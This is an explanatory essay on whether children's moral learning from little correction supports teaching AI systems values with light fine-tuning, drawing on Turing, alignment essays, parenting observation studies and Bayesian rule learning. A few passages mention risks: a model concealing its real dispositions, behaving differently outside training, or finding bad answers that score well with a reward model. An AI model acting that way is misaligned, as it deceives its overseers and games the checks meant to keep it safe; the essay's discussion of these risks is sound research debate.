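# Children's moral development as an analogy for teaching AI values with little feedback

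## What is the argument from children to AI?

Some writers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act on human values, compare training an AI system to raising a child. When a one-year-old bites her brother, her mother pulls her away and says, "No, don't bite." Her mother responds in much the same way to hitting and hair-pulling. Over the next two or three years, the girl mostly stops doing these things. She also comes to treat hurting people as wrong in general, including in ways that no adult ever mentioned. The writers reason that if a child can learn this much from so little teaching, a modest amount of training may be enough to give an AI system decent values too.

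The case slightly simplifies what developmental psychologists observe. According to Dahl (2016), in *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, hitting, biting and kicking usually become more frequent in the first half of the second year and decline over the following years, and by the age of three children judge harming others to be morally wrong. *Modeling trajectories of physical aggression from infancy to pre-school age* puts the peak later, at about two to three years, with a steep fall after it. Either way, the change takes years. Children also learn to talk and to hold back impulses in those years, so the decline alone cannot show that being told off caused it. Dahl does give a reason to think that other people's reactions matter. A child who hits someone feels no pain herself, as she would if she fell off a couch, so she has to find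 out from others that anything is wrong.

For the comparison with AI, it matters how widely children apply a moral rule. Interview studies reviewed in *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* find that three-year-olds call hitting wrong at school and at home, even if a teacher or parent allows it, and give reasons such as "because it hurts." From about the same age, children protest unprompted when they see someone harm another person, according to *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*. The evidence about permission is weaker than the reviews suggest. In *No Fair!*, an experiment with four-year-olds, about 70% thought a moral violation stays wrong when the teacher allows it, but about 64% thought the same about breaking a convention. Many of them may have been unwilling to accept breaking any rule.

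### How a language model learns

The AI systems in question are language models, which learn to predict text and which people can then use to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, and their developers train them in two main stages.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the larger stage. The model predicts each next word in a vast body of mostly human-written text. Suppose a passage reads, "Tom snatched the toy from his little sister, and she began to". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The passage continues with "cry", so training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "cry" slightly more probable in similar contexts. After an enormous number of these steps, the model predicts text well. It could hardly do so without learning a good deal about people, including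 what hurts them, what they resent and what they will excuse.

Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller stage of training that changes how a pretrained model behaves. A developer might take the question "How can I get back at my flatmate?", write a sample answer that takes the anger seriously and steers the person away from revenge, and train the model to imitate it. Alternatively, the model produces two answers, a person marks the better one, and the training procedure rewards answers of that kind. Developers call this second method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) write in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that a model absorbs the great majority of its patterns of reasoning in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly strengthens some existing behaviours and suppresses others.

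A value concept is a model's internal representation of what people regard as good or right. Pointing is training that gets a model to act on a value concept it already has, as opposed to teaching it the concept. A model fresh from pretraining will continue a cruel narrator's story cruelly and an advice column with kind, sensible advice. It can distinguish the two well enough to produce either, but it has no settled tendency to produce the kind one. Pointing is meant to supply that tendency.

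*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which models read synthetic documents about a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave. Identical fine-tuning could then point two models to different values, depending on which spec their documents had discussed. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach values with little fine-tuning. It also means that one set of examples can fit several sets of values, so a developer cannot tell from the examples alone which values a model will learn.

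### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument from children to AI comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Children get little correction compared with the richness of the norms they acquire. (Correction means any reaction that tells a learner an act was wrong, such as a prohibition, a reproof, an explanation or, for a machine, a low reward.)
2. Children manage on so little because they already understand people. They have social understanding: they can read other people's goals, beliefs, feelings and expectations.
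3. A pretrained language model already understands people and their moral talk.
4. What works for the child carries over to the model.

Conclusion: a little fine-tuning can be enough to get a pretrained model to act on human values.

The premise about social understanding explains most of why a child needs so little feedback. When the mother says "no", the girl can see that her brother is crying and her mother is upset, and she can connect the "no" with the crying. A learner with no grasp of people would have to work out whether the trouble was the teeth, the sleeve or the time of day. On this view, the correction shows the child which of the things she already notices she should care about, and pointing is supposed to do the same for a model.

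In the third premise, "understands" can simply mean that a model predicts people's reactions and sorts acts into better and worse about as well as people do, whether or not it has an inner life. That makes the premise fairly modest. The argument then depends mainly on the second premise's claim that children need little correction because of their social understanding. Part of the explanation may lie elsewhere, most obviously in innate drives that no one has to teach, such as distress at another's crying or the wish to be liked. If correction works only on a learner who has both social understanding and such drives, the conclusion does not follow, because reading a great deal of human text gives a model only the understanding.

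Different writers have supplied different parts of this argument over more than seventy years.

### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed raising a machine like a child. He was considering how to program a computer to hold a conversation like an adult. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He suggested instead writing a program that simulates a child's mind and educating that. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the starting program would be easy to write. The first child machine would probably learn badly, and the experimenter would then try another. Like evolution, this process would test variants, but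 it would be faster because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can also guess what change would fix it.

Turing's machine learned from reward and punishment, which he defined without assuming that it had feelings. A reward made the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment made it less likely. Fine-tuning with rewards follows the same broad principle. Turing taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for this to count as a real success.

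Turing also saw how little teaching by reward and punishment can convey. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, he wrote, the information that reaches the pupil "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied." A signal with two possible values, good or bad, carries at most one bit, the amount of information that settles a single yes-or-no question. So *n* signals can distinguish at most 2^*n* possibilities. Twenty signals can single out one item among about a million, but conveying a text takes many more. Turing remarked that a child would end up very sore if he had to learn the poem "Casabianca" through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" was a blow.

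The same arithmetic illustrates why pointing at values could take far less feedback than teaching them. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, a critique of the optimistic view, contains a guess that a description of human values would take up less than a gigabyte. To send a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, through reward and punishment alone, a teacher would need eight billion signals, which would take about 250 years at one a second. If the learner already has the relevant concepts and the teacher only has to indicate which of a thousand candidate standards to act on, ten signals could be enough in principle, since 2^10 is 1,024. The true number would be higher, because real corrections overlap, repeat one another and are sometimes mistaken. The gap between ten and eight billion is still why people expect a little fine-tuning to achieve a lot. However, the calculation assumes that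 the right standard is among the learner's candidates and that the learner will act on that standard once it has identified it.

Turing's remedy was to add "unemotional" channels of communication, above all language. A machine that could obey spoken or written orders would need far fewer rewards and punishments. A pretrained model has had such a channel on a scale that Turing did not imagine, since it has been trained on a large part of what people have written before it receives any rewards. Fine-tuning on sample answers also partly serves as such a channel, because a paragraph to imitate carries far more than one bit of information.

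His picture differs from the modern one in two ways. First, his child machine starts out nearly blank, whereas a pretrained model has already learned a great deal, good and bad, before fine-tuning. Second, his unemotional channel carries instructions from a teacher to a pupil, whereas hardly any pretraining text is addressed to the model. Aydin and colleagues emphasize this second difference, noting that the model takes part in none of the countless conversations in its pretraining data.

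### Better tools, and judgement before skill

The best-known recent version of the comparison is in Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The researcher Steven Byrnes quotes their passage on upbringing at length in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Pope and Belrose argue that parents cannot look inside a child's brain and adjust the connections that would change her behaviour, so they have to rely on "crude and error-prone tools": role models, and rewards and punishments that suit the child's evolved drives. They find it striking how well these tools work, since most people take on the values of their culture and most are reasonably pro-social. They add that the results are far from perfect, since many people are selfish when they can get away with it and children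 sometimes do the opposite of what their parents say out of rebelliousness.

AI developers have much better tools than parents do. They can inspect and directly change every weight in a model. They control all of the model's input, and they can reset it and rerun the same experiment as often as they like. Pope and Belrose therefore conclude that if crude methods mostly succeed with children, precise methods should do better with AI. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* quotes them as writing that raising children or training pets seems "much harder than training a friendly AI."

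This reasoning is related to the four premises, but it compares the teachers' tools rather than the learners. Better tools are a real advantage, and Byrnes accepts the facts about access to the weights. Whether the advantage is decisive depends on how much the parents' tools contribute to a child turning out well, and Byrnes attributes most of that to innate drives. Pope and Belrose's own wording is compatible with his view, since the rewards and punishments they describe act on drives the child already has.

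They also argue that values cannot be very complicated, because everyone has to share them and children have to learn them within a few years. Scientific knowledge, by contrast, can grow without limit because specialists divide it up among themselves. But children may learn something quickly either because it is simple or because they are well prepared to learn it, and the speed of their learning does not show which. The critique that quotes the argument grants that an AI system can learn what human values are, but objects that knowing what people want does not by itself make a system care about it.

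Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that an AI system's good values will probably generalise better than its abilities, meaning that they will carry over better to situations unlike those in its training. Many people who expect disaster from AI believe the opposite. Millidge's reason is that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. He argues that in child development, the ability to assess situations comes much earlier than the ability to steer them. Young children know very well what they want and when things are going wrong, even in new situations, but they are poor at making what they want happen.

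Millidge's observation does not fully support the four-premise argument, because it concerns a toddler's sense of her own wants. A two-year-old's certainty that she wants her brother's truck is not evidence of early moral judgement. The observation does support the more general idea that the ability to evaluate can develop before competence. The evidence for early moral evaluation comes from interview studies with three-year-olds, which Millidge does not discuss.

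He gives separate reasons for his claim about language models, and they bear directly on the premise that a pretrained model already understands people's moral talk. People love to discuss values, so the training text is full of them, and a model learns them mostly as a by-product of learning to predict text. He thinks models' judgements of whether a situation is ethical are not obviously worse than people's. In RLHF, the component that scores a model's answers is often a small addition to the large model, sometimes a single layer, which suggests that the large model already has most of the knowledge needed for scoring. He also took the struggles of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, as a sign that acting is harder than judging. Agents have become far more capable since he wrote, so that evidence is now somewhat weaker.

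Millidge does not claim to know which values developers should instil, or exactly how to instil them in a system that learns partly by trial and error. He also warns that a system trained hard against a scoring model may find bad answers that score well. His argument that models will understand human values is much stronger than anything he says about how they come to act on those values.

### A weak claim and a strong one

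People who invoke children in this debate may be making either of two claims. The weak claim is that some learner can be taught values with little information. If children really do get little correction relative to how much they learn, they prove this by example. That would rule out the idea that a teacher must always write out a set of values in full before any learner can acquire it. Even the critique of Pope and Belrose grants that parents need not specify mathematically everything they value, because a child already leans towards the sort of things they want.

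The strong claim is that low-information teaching will work for language models. Children are evidence for this only to the extent that models resemble them in the relevant ways, as the fourth premise asserts they do. The same critique imagines an alien child whose nature is to find goodness in sorting pebbles. Rewards could teach it to speak our language, but it might still want to sort pebbles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of AI, has long made a similar objection, that upbringing works on children through mechanisms we have no reason to expect in a computer program.

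*Sharp left turn discourse* reviews the debate over whether values or abilities generalise further. In its account, optimists reason that if a system is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful, that motivation will guide it through a wide range of new situations. Pessimists question whether the system has that motivation in the first place. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* adds a reason for doubt that would apply even if models understood people perfectly. It argues that training favours simple solutions, which helps a model that acts intelligently in training to keep doing so elsewhere, but does much less to preserve good conduct. On this view, the main danger is not that a model misunderstands what its trainers wanted.

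Good behaviour is also harder to interpret in a machine than in a child. When a child stops biting and starts comforting her brother, adults have a detailed and mostly reliable understanding of what is going on in her, drawn from evolution, culture and their own experience with children. *The challenges of bringing up AIs* objects that people apply this understanding to AI systems, which may work quite differently. A system that behaves well might have become friendly or learned to conceal, or it might behave differently once it leaves the training environment. It might also have the wrong categories, such as a notion of "suffering" that matches ours in the training cases but not in others.

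People still make the comparison, and some draw the opposite lesson from it. The computer scientist De Kai wrote a book called *Raising AI*, and the essay *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* discusses it from the standpoint of someone who had come to see AI as more like a child to raise than an enemy to contain. Aydin and colleagues start from the observation behind the first premise, that children may become decent people though nobody ever states the rules to them. They infer that values should be present in the training text from the beginning, as they are in a child's life. They see a pretrained model as a mixture of personas, or characters that the model takes on in its answers, and they think fine-tuning at the end only covers up the mixture. They have no experiments to support their alternative, but it exposes an ambiguity in the comparison. A child is corrected while her understanding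 of people is still growing, whereas a model is corrected when its understanding is largely complete. Someone who takes the child as a guide could see this difference as a head start for the model or as a missed opportunity.

The strong claim also depends on the kind of system. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* accepts that developers can shape today's weaker systems with rewards, and limits its objections to systems that surpass people, whose plans no human teacher could check. By contrast, for the first several years a parent understands the consequences of a child's actions much better than the child does.

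## How often is a young child corrected?

The argument's first premise is that children get little correction relative to how much they learn. This is wrong about the raw number of corrections, at least in the families that researchers have watched most closely. American mothers intervene with their toddlers about ten times an hour. But few of those interventions concern hurting people, and very few include an explicit moral rule.

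### Ten times an hour

The figure comes from Dahl, whose team filmed 26 families at home in visits of two and a half hours. All 26 took part when the child was 14 months old, 24 of them again at 19 months and 22 at 24 months, for a total of 72 visits and 180 hours. The mother and an older sibling under eight were present at every visit, and each visit included a meal. An observer kept out of the way while filming and logged every time the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or expressed disapproval.

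Coders who did not know the hypotheses then sorted these situations by what was at stake. Hitting, biting and kicking counted as harm to others. Climbing on furniture or putting toys in the mouth counted as danger to the child herself. Spilling food or playing with something breakable counted as inconvenience. The observer phoned the mother to ask about her motive when it was unclear from the film, typically in 30–40% of situations. Two coders independently sorted a fifth of the visits and agreed closely (0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

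The total was 1,861 situations, or 10.3 an hour, and only 6.4% of them concerned harm to others. Mothers handled those differently from the rest:

| | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of situations | 120 | 699 | 1,042 |
| Direct orders, as a share of all commands | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother compromised or gave way | 2.5% | 7% | 10% |
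| Child obeyed at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

An example of a direct order is "Don't hit your brother", as opposed to "Let's not hit each other." Mothers also offered less comfort over harm. When the child became upset, they softened their intervention in 8% of harm situations, compared with about half of inconvenience situations. The 
severity of possible injuries doesn't explain this firmness, because coders rated them as more serious in the danger situations. Corrections for harm are therefore rare but somewhat distinctive, and a child who notices her mother's reactions, including her tone of voice, can to some extent tell them apart. The overlap is still large, since toddlers also hear plenty of direct orders about spilled food.

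Mothers gave a reason in 41% of all situations, with no clear difference between the three types. When they explained why harming someone was wrong, they mentioned the victim's pain 63% of the time, as in "That'll hurt your sister." They gave a general rule, such as "We don't do that," only 11% of the time. Multiplying 41% by 11% suggests that about five of the 120 harm situations included a general rule.

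Many harmful acts brought no correction from the mother. In his dissertation on the same visits, *Mothers' Orientations to Infants' Moral, Prudential, and Pragmatic Transgressions* (2014), Dahl also counted harmful acts that mothers let pass or did not see. Mothers did not step in for 78 of the 172 harmful acts, sometimes because they were in another room. (The 120 harm situations consist of the other 94 acts and 26 cases in which the mother intervened although nobody had been harmed.) In an earlier study that he cites, mothers were more responsive, reacting to 85% of harmful acts, 62% of dangerous ones and 46% of inconvenient ones. On either set of figures, a child who took silence to mean that an act was fine would often be misled.

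### From an hour to a year

If a toddler is awake for 12 hours a day and her mother intervenes at the same rate throughout, the yearly total is

10.3 × 12 × 365 ≈ 45,000 corrections,

which would make a respectable fine-tuning dataset. Of these, 6.4%, or about 2,900, concern harm to others. That is eight a day.

The estimate may be too high for several reasons. Dahl scheduled the visits around meals because his pilot observations suggested that mothers and children clash especially often then. Every child in the sample had an older sibling at home, and siblings were the targets in 43% of the harm situations, so an only child would probably need fewer corrections for harming others. The estimate also assumes twelve waking hours a day, but Dahl assumes ten for a 14-month-old, which lowers the totals to about 38,000 and 2,400. Finally, some interventions hardly count as corrections. In roughly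 nine out of ten situations involving danger or inconvenience, the mother stepped in before the child had completed the act. Sometimes she only offered a toy, and the child might not learn from this that the act was wrong.

The observer may have changed the mothers' behaviour as well. In *A cautionary note*, researchers watched 36 families at home for seven hours in total. Parents interacted with their toddlers less, and more negatively, in the first two sessions than in the last five. Dahl's visits were five months apart, so his families had little chance to get used to the camera.

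Other features of the study lower the estimate. Dahl's team counted only mothers' interventions, so those by fathers and siblings are missing. They counted each situation once, although one could include as many as 27 actions by the mother. They also left out disputes over property and breaches of convention, which made up most of a further 6% of situations. In addition, 77% of the parents had a college degree. Minton, Kagan and Levine (1971), in *Maternal Control and Obedience in the Two-Year-Old*, observed 90 firstborn children at home and found that mothers who had not attended college were markedly more prohibitive than those who had.

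It is hard to say whether these errors make the estimate too high or too low overall, but they would have to be very large to change the conclusion that young children are corrected often. Halving Dahl's rate and assuming ten waking hours a day still gives about 19,000 corrections a year. Older observations of one-year-olds, which he reviews in the dissertation, found 10 to 20 conflicts an hour, depending on the setting and on what the researchers counted as a conflict. Twenty an hour over twelve waking hours a day would make nearly 88,000 a year. In *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses*, Bailey watched 15 mothers of children about 14 months old and recorded a command every two minutes on average, or 30 an hour. Commands include requests to do something as well as orders to stop, so that rate is higher than the rate of correction.

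A study of physical punishment suggests that parents' reports are a poor substitute for observation. The psychologist George Holden and two colleagues had parents in 33 families wear audio recorders for four to six evenings. The children averaged just under four years old. According to Southern Methodist University's *Real-time audio of corporal punishment shows kids misbehave within 10 minutes*, the recordings captured 41 occasions on which a parent hit or spanked a child, mostly for minor disobedience such as getting out of a chair. Holden put the rate at 18 times a week, whereas American parents of two-year-olds typically report about 18 times a year.

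The weekly figure of 18 should be treated with caution. Southern Methodist University's *To spank or not to spank* says the researchers recruited mothers who admitted to yelling at their children at least twice a week, and that only 15 of the 33 families spanked. Counting only evenings, 41 incidents in 15 families comes to between three and five a week per family, so the researchers must have scaled this up to cover the rest of the day. The university also calls 18 an average, while Nicholson, in *Parents Who Support Corporal Punishment Do It a Lot*, calls it a median. The gap between what parents report and what they do is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

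In 30 of the 41 incidents in the same recordings, the child misbehaved again within ten minutes. The toddlers Dahl studied obeyed the first intervention less than half the time when the issue was danger or inconvenience. A large part of any yearly total must therefore be the same few corrections repeated.

### Where adults correct less

Nearly all these counts come from the United States, and children elsewhere grow up with much less instruction. For *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, Hewlett and Roulette (2016) filmed ten infants aged 12 to 14 months among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the forests of the Congo Basin, for about an hour each in or near camp. Adults or older children gave negative feedback, such as a displeased sound or comment, 2.7 times an hour, and steered the infant away from something 1.3 times an hour. The two often happened together, so the combined rate was at most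 four an hour. That is well under half of Dahl's rate, even though Dahl counted only mothers and this study counted everyone in camp. Hewlett and Roulette heard only six verbal explanations in ten hours, and the examples they list are about digging for roots and building fires.

Much of the difference seems to come from what the adults allow. Aka caregivers hand infants knives, machetes and digging sticks, and adults rarely limit their use. Danger accounted for more than a third of the corrections in Dahl's study and inconvenience for more than half, and a child with fewer objects off limits has fewer rules to break. Corrections for harming others don't show the same difference. Negative feedback occurred on its own 13 times in the ten hours of film, generally when the infant had been hitting or pushing someone. That suggests about one correction an hour for harm, compared with 0.7 in Dahl's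 sample. Ten hours is too little to show that the Aka correct hitting more often, and four of the ten infants received no negative feedback at all. But the film gives no reason to think that Aka adults tolerate hitting, or that Aka children learn not to hit with almost no correction.

Other foraging societies treat early aggression more mildly. Lew-Levy, Lavi and colleagues (2017) reviewed 77 publications in *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Social and Gender Norms?* and found that adults rarely punish or coerce children. When small children attack each other among the San, Mbuti, Anbarra and Batek, adults separate and distract them. The mothers in Dahl's research, by contrast, used distraction least in response to harm. According to ethnographies covered by the review, Inuit families see no point in teaching children before they show signs of *ihuma*, or sense, at about five or six.

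But adults still teach these children morality in ways that a count of prohibitions would miss. Lew-Levy and colleagues found that adults in several of the societies threaten misbehaving children with bogeymen, and that adults actively teach sharing from infancy. Inuit adults play a game in which they ask a child a question that she finds personally threatening and then act out the consequences of her answers.

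The contrast in talk and instruction continues after infancy. *The cultural evolution of teaching* reports that toddlers among the Tsimane, foragers and small farmers in lowland Bolivia, hear less than a minute of speech directed to them per daylight hour. *Autonomy, Equality, and Teaching among Aka Foragers and Ngandu Farmers* (Boyette and Hewlett, 2017) followed children aged 4 to 16 and found that teaching of any kind was rare compared with learning by watching. Aka children were as likely to get negative feedback from other children as from adults. *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge* (Bira, Hewlett and Hagen, 2026) reports that the neighbouring Ngandu farmers give children about three times as much instruction as the Aka do.

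Bira and colleagues counted learning events in two Ethiopian communities, the Koygu, who identify as hunters, and the Nyangatom, who herd livestock. In 120 hours with children aged 3 to 18, they recorded 341 events, fewer than three an hour, including those in which a child simply watched or imitated someone. Teaching played a larger part in learning things whose purpose was hard to see, which they said included social norms, kinship terms and gender roles. Nyangatom children, for example, learn gestures of respect through explicit instruction, and adults correct their mistakes immediately. So even people who teach little may reserve some of their teaching for norms.

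None of these studies measured how well the children learned or followed the norms. But they make it doubtful that a child needs 45,000 corrections a year, because many children become competent members of their societies with far less instruction. At the Aka rate of at most four an hour, the same calculation gives about 17,500 a year.

### What "sparse" can still mean

Seventeen thousand corrections a year is a lot, and the eight a day that an American toddler gets for hurting others give her ample feedback on a norm like "don't hit". The premise that feedback is sparse is more plausible if it means that corrections are spread thinly across everything she has to learn. About 25,000 of the 45,000 concern inconvenience, and these are divided among many household objects, such as cups, drawers and telephones. Dahl's coders had no categories for wrongs that a toddler has hardly begun to commit,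 such as breaking a promise or cheating a friend. By adulthood, most people condemn many acts that nobody ever caught them committing, and so were never directly corrected for them.

Using Turing's figure of one bit per correction, a child corrected 45,000 times a year would receive at most 135,000 bits in three years, or about 17 kilobytes. A full description of human values is guessed to take a gigabyte. Both figures are rough, but the gap is so wide that the child must supply a great deal or learn it in other ways.

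Corrections that state a general rule are also scarce. If Dahl's percentages hold for the 2,900 yearly corrections for harm, about 1,200 of them include a reason. Roughly 750 of those mention the victim's pain, and about 130 state a general rule, or one every three days. The last estimate is based on only about five observed cases, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. An ordinary correction is closer to "No, don't hit your brother", which names one act and one victim and leaves the child to work out what else it covers. The child also will not understand every correction. Dahl cites a study in which infants early in their second year understood only 30–40% of simple requests for objects.

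## How can a few corrections teach a general rule?

When a mother tells her daughter "No, don't bite your brother", the correction fits many rules. She could mean that biting is wrong, that hurting people is wrong, or that all rough behaviour is wrong. She could even mean only that her daughter must not bite this brother before lunch. Further corrections will rule out some of these, but some odd rule will always fit everything the child has heard so far. A child who arrives at a sensible general rule must therefore favour some rules over others from the start. Bayesian learning theory gives the most exact account of how she could do this, by setting out how a learner should shift her confidence between hypotheses as evidence comes in.

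### The size principle

Suppose a child is considering two rules. Rule A, "don't hurt people", forbids ten things she can do. Rule B, "don't be rough", forbids those ten and thirty more, such as slamming doors and throwing cups. Her mother gives biting, hitting and pulling hair as examples of what she must not do. All three fit both rules, so the child may seem to have learned nothing about which one her mother means.

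But a Bayesian learner also asks how probable the examples would be under each rule. If the mother picks her examples at random from the acts that her rule forbids, each act has a probability of 1/10 under rule A and 1/40 under rule B. For *n* examples, the probability is

(1/size)^*n*,

where size is the number of acts the rule covers. The three examples have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under rule A and 1 in 64,000 under rule B. If the child began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now favour rule A by 64 to 1. The reasoning is that three quarters of the acts under rule B involve doors, cups and other objects. A mother who meant rule B would have had to hit on three acts against people in a row, and the chance of that is one in 64.

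This is the size principle. When two rules fit all the examples, each example multiplies the odds in favour of the narrower one. The child's starting opinion also matters. If she had begun by thinking rule B ten times as likely as rule A, the same three examples would leave her favouring rule A by only 6.4 to 1. One example outside rule A, such as slamming a door, would eliminate it, however strongly she had favoured it.

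The size principle comes from research on how children learn words. A child who hears a new word three times, each time for a Dalmatian, has reason to suspect that it means Dalmatians and not dogs in general. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to morality, offering rational learning as an explanation for why people draw such fine moral distinctions. The two established explanations were that emotions produce the distinctions, and that people have an innate moral grammar, modelled on the innate principles that the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed for language. In a 2015 talk with the same title, Nichols said that the size principle could explain how children interpret possible rules on "scant and equivocal evidence".

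### When corrections merely happen

The 64 to 1 result assumes that the mother chose her examples to illustrate a rule. But most of the corrections Dahl observed in American homes were reactions to something the toddler did for her own reasons. Suppose the girl bites her brother and her mother says "no". The mother would have said "no" under either rule A or rule B, so the odds stay at 1 to 1, and three hundred more corrections for hurting people would not change them.

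A child in this position has to learn from acts that one rule forbids and the other allows. If she slams a door and her mother objects, rule A is wrong. If her mother lets it pass, that is evidence for rule A, and it is stronger the more reliably her mother reacts to violations. If her mother enforced rule B only as reliably as the mothers in Dahl's dissertation reacted to harmful acts, she would let a slammed door pass about 45% of the time. Under rule A, she would always let it pass. One silence would therefore favour rule A by only 2.2 to 1, and three would favour it by about 11 to 1.

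Mistaken corrections also slow the child down. Suppose one correction in twenty is a mistake, because the mother misjudged what happened or was tired, and these mistakes fall at random on any of a hundred acts. Then one correction for slamming a door no longer rules out rule A, even if the mother otherwise chooses her examples to illustrate the rule. The three earlier examples favour rule A by about 61 to 1 and the slammed door favours rule B by about 49 to 1, so the child is left almost undecided.

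How fast a child learns thus depends heavily on what she assumes about her teacher. A child who treats every correction as a chosen example will learn quickly, but she will sometimes be wrong. She may conclude that only hurting people is forbidden, when she hasn't been corrected for slamming a door only because she hasn't slammed one yet. Her assumption works better when an adult does choose the examples, as in a warning before a playdate ("no hitting, no biting") or a story with a moral. Ordinary family life includes both chosen examples and corrections of whatever the child happens to do, and a child who could tell them apart would learn more from each.

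### Why the narrowest rule doesn't win

The size principle also makes it harder to explain how children learn general rules, because it always favours narrower ones. Rule C, for example, forbids only three acts (biting, hitting and pulling hair). After three chosen examples, it is favoured over "don't hurt people" by (10/3)^3, or about 37 to 1. If the mother gives ten examples and keeps to the same three acts, the ratio grows to about 170,000 to 1. A learner who followed only the size principle would end up with a list of the acts she had heard about.

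Children avoid this, so something else must make them less likely to adopt rules like C. In Bayesian terms, the child has to find such a rule very implausible before she hears any examples, by a margin of more than 37 to 1 in this case. She might do so because the category "biting, hitting and pulling hair, but not kicking" has no use apart from this one rule, whereas "acts that hurt someone" also helps her predict who will cry and who will hit back. What she learns is general mainly because of the categories she already has, and the corrections help her choose among them.

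Varied corrections therefore teach more about a general rule than repeated ones. A single correction for kicking eliminates rule C, whereas a tenth correction for biting makes it seem more plausible. A toddler who hears "don't bite" fifty times may learn to take it more seriously, but she learns little about what else the rule covers.

The premise that children learn a lot from a little is therefore reasonable only if the right rule is one of fairly few candidates that the child seriously considers. The arithmetic doesn't show whether she is born with those candidates or builds them from experience.

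### Rules about acts and rules about outcomes

Nichols and his colleagues studied a distinction that adults rarely explain to children. A household might have the rule "don't drop toys on the floor", which only a person who drops a toy can break. Or the rule might be "there must be no toys on the floor", which a person also breaks by walking past a toy and leaving it there. The first rule is act-based, meaning that it forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it. The ban on stealing is also act-based, since it doesn't oblige anyone to prevent every theft. So is the rule that people should keep their promises.

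The size principle could explain how people learn which kind of rule they are dealing with. The act-based rule is narrower because it forbids only dropping toys, while the other rule also forbids leaving them lying around. If every example of rule-breaking involves someone dropping a toy, the act-based rule becomes more likely with each example.

*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that in experiments, one example of a person intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule. The size principle can hardly explain this alone, because if the broader rule covered twice as many cases, one example would favour the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. The participants must have already leaned towards act-based rules.

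People may be born with this bias, but Ayars and Nichols propose that they learn it by forming what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis, a general expectation about what hypotheses in some area tend to be like. For example, someone who has opened ten bags of marbles and found that each held a single colour cannot predict the colour in an eleventh, but needs to draw only one marble from it to guess the colour of the rest. Similarly, Ayars and Nichols suggest that most of the rules people learn are act-based, so people come to expect the next one to be act-based too.

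If they are right, rapid learning from one example can result from slow learning earlier on. Someone who watched only the final step would greatly underestimate how much evidence the learner had used. The participants had already spent a lifetime learning rules, so the experiments cannot show how this works in toddlers, but they do suggest being cautious about any claim that a learner needed "only one example".

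In his book *Rational rules*, Nichols gives statistical accounts of several other features of moral systems. One is a principle of liberty, by which people assume that anything no rule forbids is permitted. A child could reasonably infer this principle, since adults mostly tell her what she must not do and seldom list what she may do. With it, she doesn't have to ask permission for everything. But if no one has mentioned a particular wrong, such as cheating a friend, she will conclude that it is permitted unless she already has a rule broad enough to cover it.

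### Corrections as messages

So far the child has been working out which rule best fits a set of forbidden acts. She can do better if she also considers why her mother is reacting. Unlike a burn from a hot stove, her mother's frown is meant to teach her something, and she can ask herself what that is. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that this makes learning from another person's approval and disapproval different from ordinary learning by reward.

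The two views lead to different predictions about how people teach. For example, an owner might teach her dog to follow a garden path to the door by praising every step along it. A dog that only wanted praise could keep stepping back and forth to earn more, unless the scolding for each backward step outweighed the praise. The owner ought to guard against this if she thinks of praise as a reward. She has no reason to worry if she thinks of it as a message that roughly means "that step was right", because a dog that understood the message would continue to the door.

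*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two experiments that used a virtual animal-training task to distinguish these views. In the first, people gave feedback on isolated actions, and in the second they trained a learner over time. In both, people gave feedback as if they were commenting on an action, not as if they expected the learner to maximise its total reward. The title of a later paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues states the same conclusion: *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

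People also treat punishment as a message when they think about receiving it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it communicates something. If punishment worked only as an incentive, the harmful one should work better. But this experiment measured what people expect, and they could be wrong about what changes behaviour. Similarly, the animal-training experiments show how people teach but not how toddlers learn.

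In experiments by Dahl and Tran (2016), most preschoolers guessed that a firm, stern voice was a reaction to someone being hurt, and that a more cheerful voice was a reaction to an inconvenience. So by preschool age, children can use the tone of a prohibition to work out what kind of wrong it concerns. This would help a child choose among the candidate rules. If her mother uses the same stern voice for biting, hitting and hair-pulling but a milder one for slamming doors, she has a reason to group the first three together.

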